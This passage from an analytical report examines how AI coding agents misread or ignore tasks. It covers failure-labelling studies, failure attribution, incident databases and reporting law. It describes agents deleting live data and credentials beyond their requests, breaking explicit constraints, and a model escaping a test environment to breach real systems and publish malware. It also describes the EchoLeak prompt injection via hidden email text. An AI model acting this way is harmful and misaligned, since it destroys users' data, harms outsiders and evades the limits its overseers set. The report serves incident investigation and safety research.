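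| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | The agent used one command shell's syntax in another. |

Misread intent accounts for about 4,300 episodes, or roughly one for every five sessions. Across all symptoms, the only harm to the developer in 90.50% of episodes was wasted effort or lost trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The harm was limited partly because the developers were watching. Few logs showed how an episode ended, but in 91.49% of the cases where they did, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back.

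The 26.95% also leaves out some errors in how agents understood their tasks. An agent that misdiagnoses a project has misread its situation, and one that overreaches may have misread its scope or authority. The categories overlap, so adding them wouldn't give a reliable total.

Of the misread-intent episodes, 44.10% are labelled as caused by an underspecified request. The developer who asked "could we paginate?" hadn't said how readers should move between pages. A clarifying question would probably have prevented many of these errors. The remaining episodes are labelled with a different cause or none.

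### Misread or ignored

Tang and colleagues' labels mostly can't show whether an agent that broke a clear rule misunderstood it, lost track of it or overrode it. The choice between "misread intent" and a broken constraint depends more on how clearly the developer wrote than on what the agent understood. Their codebook reserves "misread intent" for requests that left room for interpretation. If the instruction was explicit, the episode counts as a broken constraint, whatever the agent took the instruction to mean.

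The study attributes 73.68% of broken constraints to "instruction-following failure", a label that applies when an agent didn't follow a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains why. This mostly restates the symptom. It is also the most common cause in the whole study, at 36.49% of episodes, and another 26.85% of episodes are labelled "cannot determine". The study therefore doesn't identify what led to the error in most episodes, which is a limitation but better than guessing.

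A further 4.30% of episodes are labelled "context loss", which the codebook applies whether the agent forgot an earlier instruction or chose not to consult it. The label therefore doesn't separate out instructions that were lost when the software compacted the session. The log records what the developer typed, which may differ from what was still in the prompt when the agent acted. Some of the broken constraints could therefore be lost instructions, as Summer Yue believed hers was.

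One of the study's examples shows how blurred the boundary is between misreading a request and breaking an explicit constraint. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the login system destroyed existing user data, according to the developer, and its later changes would have deleted the data again. The case is labelled "broke an explicit constraint", yet according to its description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The first deletion looks more like a misreading of what the developer wanted to preserve, and only the later changes clearly conflict with something the developer had said.

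### How far labellers agree about causes

To test the labels, two researchers independently classified 100 episodes and then settled their differences. The table shows how often they initially agreed and how often GPT-5.4 matched their final labels.

| Question | Agreement between the researchers | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the symptom? | 79% | 84% |
| What was the cause? | 65% | 72% |
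| How severe was the damage? | 71% | 64% |
| Did the log show a resolution? | 92% | 96% |

The researchers agreed less about causes than about anything else, and some of their 65% agreement was luck. If two people assigned causes at random, using each label about as often as the study did, they would agree roughly 22% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be about (0.65 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is an estimate because the label frequencies come from GPT-5.4. Tang and colleagues report plain agreement instead, since kappa can look misleadingly low when a few labels dominate.

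Using a different model probably wouldn't make the cause labels more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 chose the same cause for 60% of a shared set of episodes, close to the rate for the two people. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 each question in a separate prompt instead of all at once, its cause labels matched its original ones only 61% of the time.

The slide example suggests one reason for the disagreement. Its symptom labels include "misread intent", meaning the agent misunderstood what the developer wanted. But its cause is labelled "scope overreach", which the codebook defines as knowing what the developer requested and choosing to do more. The two labels are hard to reconcile, and a labeller has little basis in a chat log for choosing between them.

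Tang and colleagues argue that isolated labelling errors are unlikely to change their overall patterns. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but if labellers tend to choose "instruction-following failure" whenever they can't see a reason, a larger sample would have the same bias. The 44.10% figure is therefore a rough guide to how many misreadings begin with a vague request, but the cause label on a single episode is too unreliable to use for choosing a repair.

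### What users report as a violation

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers more serious failures. The researchers collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of those 547 as high or critical severity.

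Constraint violations were the most common type, with 221 incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas define these as failing to follow an explicit constraint or disregarding a direct instruction. They have a separate label for forgetting the state of a session, but none for misreading a request.

In one of their main examples, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. The agent might have disregarded the instruction, or it might have taken "code" to exclude configuration files, much as the Replit agent may have misread its freeze. Most people would label the change a violation in either case.

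Al Hasan and Biswas also label contributing factors. The most common is "instruction prioritization failure", with 244 incidents. They attribute it to the model's attention favouring the code it is rewriting, which leads it to disregard prohibitions. Their evidence can't establish this, because public issues rarely include the agent's internal record and often omit the user's prompt. They acknowledge the missing prompts and say they don't try to infer the intent behind a prompt. To separate faults in the model from faults in the software around it, they examined only 15 incidents, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software.

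Their annotators agreed far more than Tang and colleagues' did, with kappas of 0.93 on 30 issues and 1.00 on 39. However, the annotators had first practised together on 100 issues, and the scores measure their agreement with the lead author's labels. Such training makes labels consistent, which is valuable, but annotators can still agree on the wrong cause.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how often each failure happens. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures described on Reddit into 23 categories, then asked 73 experienced users which kinds they had experienced. The ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking from users' experience (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the second ranking is rough, but the comparison doesn't support treating complaint counts as failure rates.

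None of the 23 categories is named for misreading a request. "Instruction violation" makes up 13.0% of the reported failures, and "planning failure" makes up 1.8%. The latter includes planning work that the user never asked for. This may be partly because users see what they typed and what the agent did, and a misunderstood instruction then looks much like an ignored one.

### Guessing instead of asking

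Researchers who write the requests themselves have every prompt. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how far-reaching a mistake would be. The files, tools and correct answer stay the same, so the fully specified request is a matched control for the vaguer ones.

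After each run, a program checks what changed and records a violation if the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required. Across five combinations of agent software and model, 27.0% to 46.3% of runs contained a violation. Ji and colleagues' headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

Vagueness about the target had the largest effect. When agents acted on a request that named a unique target, they chose a wrong one 9.6% of the time. This rose to 75.1% with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect. Raising the stakes had almost no effect, since agents acted about as often and as safely when a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

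This is good evidence that missing information leads agents to act on the wrong thing, but weaker evidence of what the agents believed. An agent that noticed five possible targets and guessed one gets the same score as an agent that noticed only one. Some violations may not involve a misreading, because an agent can choose the right target and then use too broad a command.

Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS deletion as a real case of an underspecified instruction. They may be right, but Jer Crane never published the request.

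When a target is ambiguous, the agent should usually ask. MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, includes "fail to ask for clarification", in which an agent meets unclear or incomplete information and carries on without requesting what it needs. According to Tang and colleagues, the 14 modes were derived from 1,642 recorded runs.

In the `orders_test` case, this MAST label would fit an agent that saw recent orders in the table, suspected they might be real and deleted them anyway. A reviewer might also apply it to an agent that never suspected anything. The two cases need different fixes, because an agent that feels certain has no reason to use a button for asking questions. The label records only that the agent didn't ask, so reviewers still have to find out whether it had noticed anything to ask about.

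Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that how often an agent asks questions depends on the software running the model as well as the model itself. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software, compared with 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs with either of two agent programs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%.

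### Doing more than the request

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more than they were asked when given a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some live credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the credentials.

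The researchers call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read sensitive information. They decide in advance what each request authorises, which makes scoring consistent, though users might sometimes disagree with those decisions. When a person rechecked 50 results, the scoring program had caught every violation the person found, but the person judged that about a quarter of the runs it flagged weren't violations. All of those false alarms came from one type of scenario.

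The study compared 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent may do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 13 scenarios (17.1%) without the statement and in none with it. If the statement made no difference, each of those 13 scenarios would have been equally likely to show overstepping only with the statement, and the probability of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it.

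This design helps distinguish misreading the scope from ignoring it. Oversteps that disappear when the user states the scope probably happened because agents inferred it wrongly. Those that remain need another explanation, such as agents misunderstanding the statement or disregarding it. The result applies to groups of runs, so it can't be used to determine what caused a particular overstep.

The 17.1-point effect is also at the high end. It shrank to 2.6 points for the same agent and model on the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, files and other details. The agent software had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which is set up to ask before continuing. The model presumably misjudges the scope about as often in both, so much of the difference may come from whether the software gives the user a chance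 to correct the mistake.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on about 7,400 simple, direct tasks, such as completing a function or deleting a named file. It counted unrequested changes to code, files or the surrounding system, among other errors. When completing a function, OpenHands running GPT-5 altered the function's written description in 59.33% of cases, compared with 2.17% for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

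Do and colleagues conclude that agents misuse their tools and that better prompting wouldn't fix this. Their evidence about prompting is weak, because the remedy that reduced misbehaviour by up to 52% combines new tools with written guidelines, which are a form of prompting. An agent may also have altered a description because it thought rewriting was part of the job, which would mean it misread the scope of the request.

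The five studies use "violation" in different ways, so their rates aren't comparable:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Does it separate a misread request from an ignored one? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Something the developer pushed back on | Partly, according to whether the request was clear |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Harm that a user reported during ordinary work | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Acting on the wrong object, or more broadly than necessary | No, but it isolates the effect of missing information |
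| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorised change or sensitive read | Partly, across groups of runs with and without a stated scope |
| Do and colleagues | Mainly unrequested changes during a simple task | No |

### Searching for the first decisive error

The labels in these studies describe a failure as a whole. In automated failure attribution, a program, usually built around a language model, reads the record of a failed run and tries to identify the decisive step, where the failure began.

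Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, set out a counterfactual definition of that step. Let σ be the recorded run, and let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g(σ, i) be the run with step i corrected. Step i is at fault if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

The test for a step is whether the failed run would have succeeded if the agent had got that step right. Several steps can pass this test, so researchers usually look for the earliest. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure.

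The definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a dataset built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but accuracy in finding the exact step was only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results were much better by 2026. *FALAT* (2026) reported 46.0% accuracy in identifying the responsible step in algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% in hand-crafted ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported overall accuracy of 50.0% for the step and 72.3% for the agent, which it achieved by filtering out irrelevant parts of the run before judging it. Some of the improvement since 2025 could be due to different test sets. At 50.0% accuracy, a reviewer relying on the program would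 still start from the wrong step half the time.

The higher figure for naming the agent doesn't help with most incidents in this field. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can name the right agent but pick the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in a run. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents each involved only one agent, so naming it would not show which step went wrong.

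Benchmarks generally score a program that diagnoses agent failures by checking its answer against a step that someone has already marked as the point where the agent went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such marks as costly to produce and often ambiguous. The ambiguity matters most when an agent forms a false belief early but does nothing wrong until later.

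#### A worked trace

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks the agent to "clean up the test data", and wants it to leave real orders alone. The agent takes six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Is anything wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables and finds `orders_test` | No |
| 2 | Writes "the name shows this is test data" and asks for the table's size | The assumption is false, but the query is harmless. |
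| 3 | Counts the rows | No |
| 4 | Checks that no other table depends on this one | No |
| 5 | Runs `DROP TABLE orders_test;` | This is the first wrong action, and it deletes real orders. |
| 6 | Reports that the test data is gone | The report repeats the false assumption. |

A method that looks for the earliest incorrect action correctly marks step 5, because every command before it was harmless. But this traces the incident only to the last command before the harm, and the agent's misunderstanding of the task had already appeared at step 2.

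The counterfactual definition could point to either step. Correcting step 5 saves the orders, and correcting step 2, so that the agent checks where the rows came from, probably does too. If the record includes the agent's reasoning and the labeller treats a false statement as an error, the earliest decisive step is 2. If the record contains only commands and results, nothing at step 2 looks wrong, and the label moves to step 5. ROGUE-AI's root-cause labels, which favour the cause closest to the agent's decision, would also tend to point to the deletion.

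Some benchmarks give credit for near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a score in which any answer within a fixed number of steps of the correct one counts as correct. This is sensible when a programmer only needs to know roughly where to look. But with an allowance of three steps, a program that marked the deletion at step 5 would get full credit for finding the assumption at step 2. The score would not distinguish a faulty command from a fault in how the agent understood its task.

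These methods can still save a reviewer time in a run with hundreds of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a wrong decision at step 7 may go unnoticed until tests fail much later. A reviewer could start from the marked step, write down what the agent must have assumed for that step to make sense, and search backwards for where the assumption first appeared.

Sometimes that search will lead outside the run. Wang, Li and colleagues criticise the counterfactual definition for leaving out the prompt that the agent receives before it starts. If the shop's project notes had described `orders_test` as disposable, the agent would have started with the false belief, and the notes would need correcting.

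## What incident databases and reporting rules record about causes

Tracing an error back through a run requires a recording of the run, and usually only the companies involved have one. Everyone else depends on public incident databases and on the reports that a few laws require developers to file. These sources are good records of what an agent did and whom it harmed, but they seldom include how the agent understood its task.

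### One incident in the public record

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections of incident reports. The database groups published reports about the same event into a numbered entry. *Incident 1628* (2026), for example, covers the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a security test.

The entry's three-sentence description records that the model published the package "while pursuing a fictional target" and summarises the damage to real systems. Other fields name the alleged developer (Anthropic), the alleged deployers (including Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test) and the harmed parties (unidentified companies), but no field gives a cause.

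The editor dated the incident 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it, and explained in a note that Anthropic didn't say when the run took place. Two other entries from the same disclosure are grouped with this one, so a chart of incidents by date could show several break-ins on a day when there may have been none.

Sixteen reports support the entry, 14 from news outlets and two from Anthropic, but almost all of its information comes from Anthropic. The journalists worked mainly from the company's own disclosure, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations and that neither had noticed the intrusion.

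Anthropic's change of diagnosis is in the entry, but it is easy to miss. The editors attached an abridged version of the September assessment as a "post-incident response" and left it out of the description. What readers learn about the model's construal depends on how far they click:

- The description mentions a fictional target and real systems, so a reader could guess that the model confused the two.
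- BleepingComputer's article quotes the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 decided that the internet was staged partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates. But the article also repeats the July diagnosis, which Anthropic later withdrew.
- Only the September assessment warns that the model's stated belief may not have driven its actions.

This case is unusually well documented because Anthropic published the model's reasoning. By contrast, none of the reports on the Replit deletion include the prompt.

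### How the collections classify causes

The database also hosts several taxonomies, sets of labels that editors can add to an entry. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the one most concerned with causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, it connects a system's goal and technical methods to the likely technical causes of a failure. Labellers mark each item as "known" or "potential", a sensible precaution when they are working from news stories.

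The causes listed in GMF are properties of the technology. Ezell and colleagues cite the case of a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups, which was labeled "distributional bias". They point out that better information could show, for instance, whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. Entry 1628 displays no labels from them.

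Broad labels can hide the difference that a reviewer needs to see. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents. Two crashes involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking triggered one crash, and in the other the car misidentified a stop sign. A taxonomy could classify both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions.

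The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. It carries a notice that the results don't represent the OECD's official views. The monitor has two records of Anthropic's July incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July and lists harm to rights and reputation. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September and lists harm to property and reputation. The second record also gives the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were breaking into computers.

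Both summaries attribute the incidents to misconfigured test environments, and neither mentions the models' reasoning. The duplication may come from how the monitor groups articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor uses a four-day window, which can split one incident into several.

The OECD's common reporting framework, which is separate from the monitor, lists 29 criteria for people who file reports. It covers causes in more detail than the monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues describe questions about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse, and space to describe failures in the data, the model or the system. Someone filing a report could record a misread task in that space, but none of the categories Sidhu and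 colleagues mention would prompt them to.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is the only one of these collections designed for agents. Enkrypt AI presents it as an equivalent of CVE, the numbering system for software security flaws. Each record must quote a sentence from a source that staff have retrieved. The registry categorizes incidents by who acted, how independently the agent was working, what triggered the event and whether a safeguard held.

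Those are useful questions, but the sources often lack the information to answer them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. Enkrypt AI advertises that the registry covers what an agent "could touch", yet the tool-access field is "unknown" in all 487. Kumar and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing these gaps, especially since their employer sells security products for agents.

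The registry also maps its records to ten agent risks defined by OWASP, a software-security non-profit. One is "tool misuse", in which an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges. In the `orders_test` case, that label would fit whether the agent misunderstood "clean up", mistook the live database for a copy, or mistyped the table's name.

### What the collections do well

An incident database should be judged by what it was set up to do. Its most basic use is to keep people from forgetting past incidents. For example, the FAA's remedy for a wrong-runway takeoff in 1989 might have helped at Lexington if anyone had remembered it. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

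Editors can also give an event its own entry when press coverage has focused on something else. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that an Anthropic model escaped a test environment and then, unprompted, posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic disclosed this on 7 April, but press coverage focused on the model's hacking ability, and the event had no entry of its own until 30 July.

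Patterns are easier to see when incidents are listed together. An AI Incident Database page that groups agent incidents lists two reported deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol next to each other, one of a founder's home directory and one of an engineer's live database. This doesn't establish a shared cause, but it helps a reviewer decide where to look. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used 1,901 incidents for a different purpose, to check whether companies had disclosed the relevant kinds of risk in their filings to the US securities regulator.

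The pattern most relevant to misread tasks comes from the Agent Incident Registry, where 92 recorded incidents involved no attacker and 87 of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker always plants an instruction. A company that relied on those tests would never check whether its agent can destroy a database without an attacker's involvement.

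Counting recorded incidents is risky because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, the total depends on how often people report incidents and how widely they use AI, as well as on how often AI does harm. Entries also cover very different numbers of cases. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few entries summarised many cases.

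The mix of sources can affect the figures just as much. In the Agent Incident Registry, 38% of records involve real harm, but that figure depends mostly on how many of the others are researchers' demonstrations. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share is 24%. It rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will do damage.

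### Why press reports seldom reach the construal

A victim sees the damage and can usually find the command that caused it, so those are the facts journalists learn. The prompt and the reasoning trace stay with the user, the company that deployed the agent or the model's developer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on 9,705 news articles, describes its material as what organisations choose to communicate and what courts, regulators and journalists make visible.

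*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news reports favour novel or emotional stories with measurable harm, and miss technical incidents. If an agent misreads its task but a permission check stops it in time, the case has almost no chance of appearing in them. ROGUE-AI's source checks showed that published stories can also be wrong.

More technical sources don't entirely solve the problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from its own tests, developers' publications and companies that shared them anonymously. METR includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, but warns that public material is often too limited to interpret easily. Someone must rule out an honest misreading of the task before deciding that an agent acted deliberately. When METR has only a developer's short description, it relies on the developer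 having done this properly.

### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues published their framework in August 2025 to identify the missing information. It sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles these system and contextual factors. They are the most direct cause of the harm, and the other two groups help explain them.

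The framework divides cognitive errors into four stages. Here is how they might apply to the `orders_test` deletion:

| Stage | Possible error | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooked a row containing a real address. | The query's output and the reasoning trace |
| Understanding | It saw the row but assumed the address was made up. | The reasoning trace |
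| Decision-making | It took "clean up" to mean deleting the table. | The developer's request and the reasoning trace |
| Action execution | It meant to delete `orders_test_old` and left off `_old`. | The plan in the trace and the command it ran |

These stages don't exactly match this report's five kinds of misreading. Ezell and colleagues put misinterpreting the user's intentions under decision-making, whereas mistaking a live database for a copy is an error of understanding. If the software dropped the backup instruction during compaction, the main cause was a system factor, and the agent may have reasoned well from what was left.

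Investigators need three kinds of records to test such explanations. Activity logs hold the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its reasoning and its actions. System records identify the exact version of the model and software, the settings and any recent changes. Tool records show what each tool allowed, its state before and after use, the errors it returned and how the agent got access. A record of how the agent got access would have been valuable at PocketOS, where the agent found its token in an unrelated file.

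Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, version numbers and basic descriptions of the tools, while developers keep the complete records for investigators who ask. This division is sensible, but their table of evidence links the user's prompt to contextual factors and not to cognitive errors. That omission is odd, because a reviewer has to read the request to tell whether the agent misunderstood it.

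Kumar and colleagues' worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Public information explains part of the incident. Copilot's software didn't filter out the malicious email or block the outgoing data, which is a system factor. The attacker's message was in an inbox that Copilot could read, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Marking untrusted text more clearly might prevent the first error but would do little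 to prevent the second. Investigators would need the prompts and reasoning traces to tell which error occurred, and the change records to judge Microsoft's repair.

### Privacy and deleted logs

The records that best show how an agent understood its task also intrude most on people's privacy. A complete log of an email agent contains the emails, including those from people who never agreed to use AI. Removing names only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymised data.

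Companies have good reasons to delete logs quickly. When Ezell and colleagues checked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage, except where the law requires it.

Some incidents take much longer than a month to surface. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. A fourth took place in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic still had the transcripts because the break-ins happened during its own tests. If they had happened in customers' sessions under a 30-day retention limit, with nothing flagged, the evidence for the July and September diagnoses would have been gone.

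Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that a company can extend once an investigation looks necessary, with longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. This seems the best available compromise. Longer storage would also be reasonable for agents that can delete live data, since a company knows about that ability before anything goes wrong.

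Someone still has to request the logs in time. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package belonged to people who had never dealt with the model and couldn't see its transcript. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the harm may hold the necessary record and might not check it without outside prompting. Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

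### What the law requires

Reporting laws could close this gap, because a regulator can demand records that a journalist can't. The current ones mostly don't.

| Rule | What a company must report | What it must explain about the cause | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The result of an investigation | Automatic event logs, generally for at least six months |
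| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the model | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the inputs used | Incident documentation, for at least five years |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at the most advanced developers | A short description of the incident | Nothing specific to the session |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same category as California | A short description of the incident | Nothing specific to the session |

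None of these rules expressly requires a company to preserve both the instruction an agent received and its reasoning trace.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. They must then investigate, and until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Sidhu and colleagues report that on the European Commission's draft form, providers describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive root cause for a final report. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, so these rules usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent. Some of the high-risk rules also don't apply until 2027 or later.

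The Code of Practice comes closest to what a reviewer needs. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for powerful general-purpose models. Its root-cause analysis has to cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs. An investigator could reasonably read "inputs" to include the user's instruction and whatever the agent had read, but the Code doesn't mention reasoning traces here. The five-year retention requirement applies to what the company gathered about the incident, so it doesn't help if the company deleted the session before noticing that anything was wrong.

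California sets a much higher threshold. Its definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that greatly increases such a risk. Mythos 5's package and the deletions at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club probably meet none of these criteria. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours.

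The reports also won't add much to the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to combine its reports or share them publicly, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure.

### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, including accounts they wouldn't give in public. NASA removes identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA, which can punish pilots, generally doesn't use the reports against them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system puts just culture into practice by having people report to an organisation that can't punish them.

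Ezell and colleagues call for confidential channels or repositories for agent incidents, where experts could study sensitive material such as reasoning traces. METR's list is a small precedent, since it includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. An engineer could use such a channel to report having given an agent too much access, and a developer could submit a prompt that it would never publish.

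One objection to confidentiality is that it would protect companies from criticism they deserve. Ezell and colleagues also worry that private analysis may never lead to public accountability, and suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends. Anthropic's case gives the objection some force. Because Anthropic published its July diagnosis, outsiders could compare it with the different one in September. In a confidential system, the correction might have replaced the original without outsiders knowing.

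Anonymity would also be harder to maintain than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A report of a model that published a malicious package during a hacking test would point to very few of them. Removing enough detail to hide the company could remove the wording of the prompt, which reviewers need most.

A pilot can describe what the runway looked like, but an engineer whose agent deleted a table can only describe second-hand how the agent understood the task. An AI version of the system would therefore have to accept logs as well as written accounts. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators and other bodies receiving these logs might lack the expertise to interpret them.

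NASA's reporting system is good, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its reports can't be used to measure how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. The system had also existed for 30 years when flight 5191 crashed, yet the crew never learned that the new taxi route had confused other pilots in the preceding week.

These objections are strongest for incidents that hurt outsiders, who have a right to know what happened and who was responsible, and much weaker for near misses. For example, an agent might try to delete `orders_test` because it took the table for disposable data, and fail only because its login couldn't delete tables. No newspaper would cover that and none of the laws above would require a report, yet the shop's engineers would have the full session and little reason to hide it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near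 misses involving AI, so a confidential channel could start with near misses.
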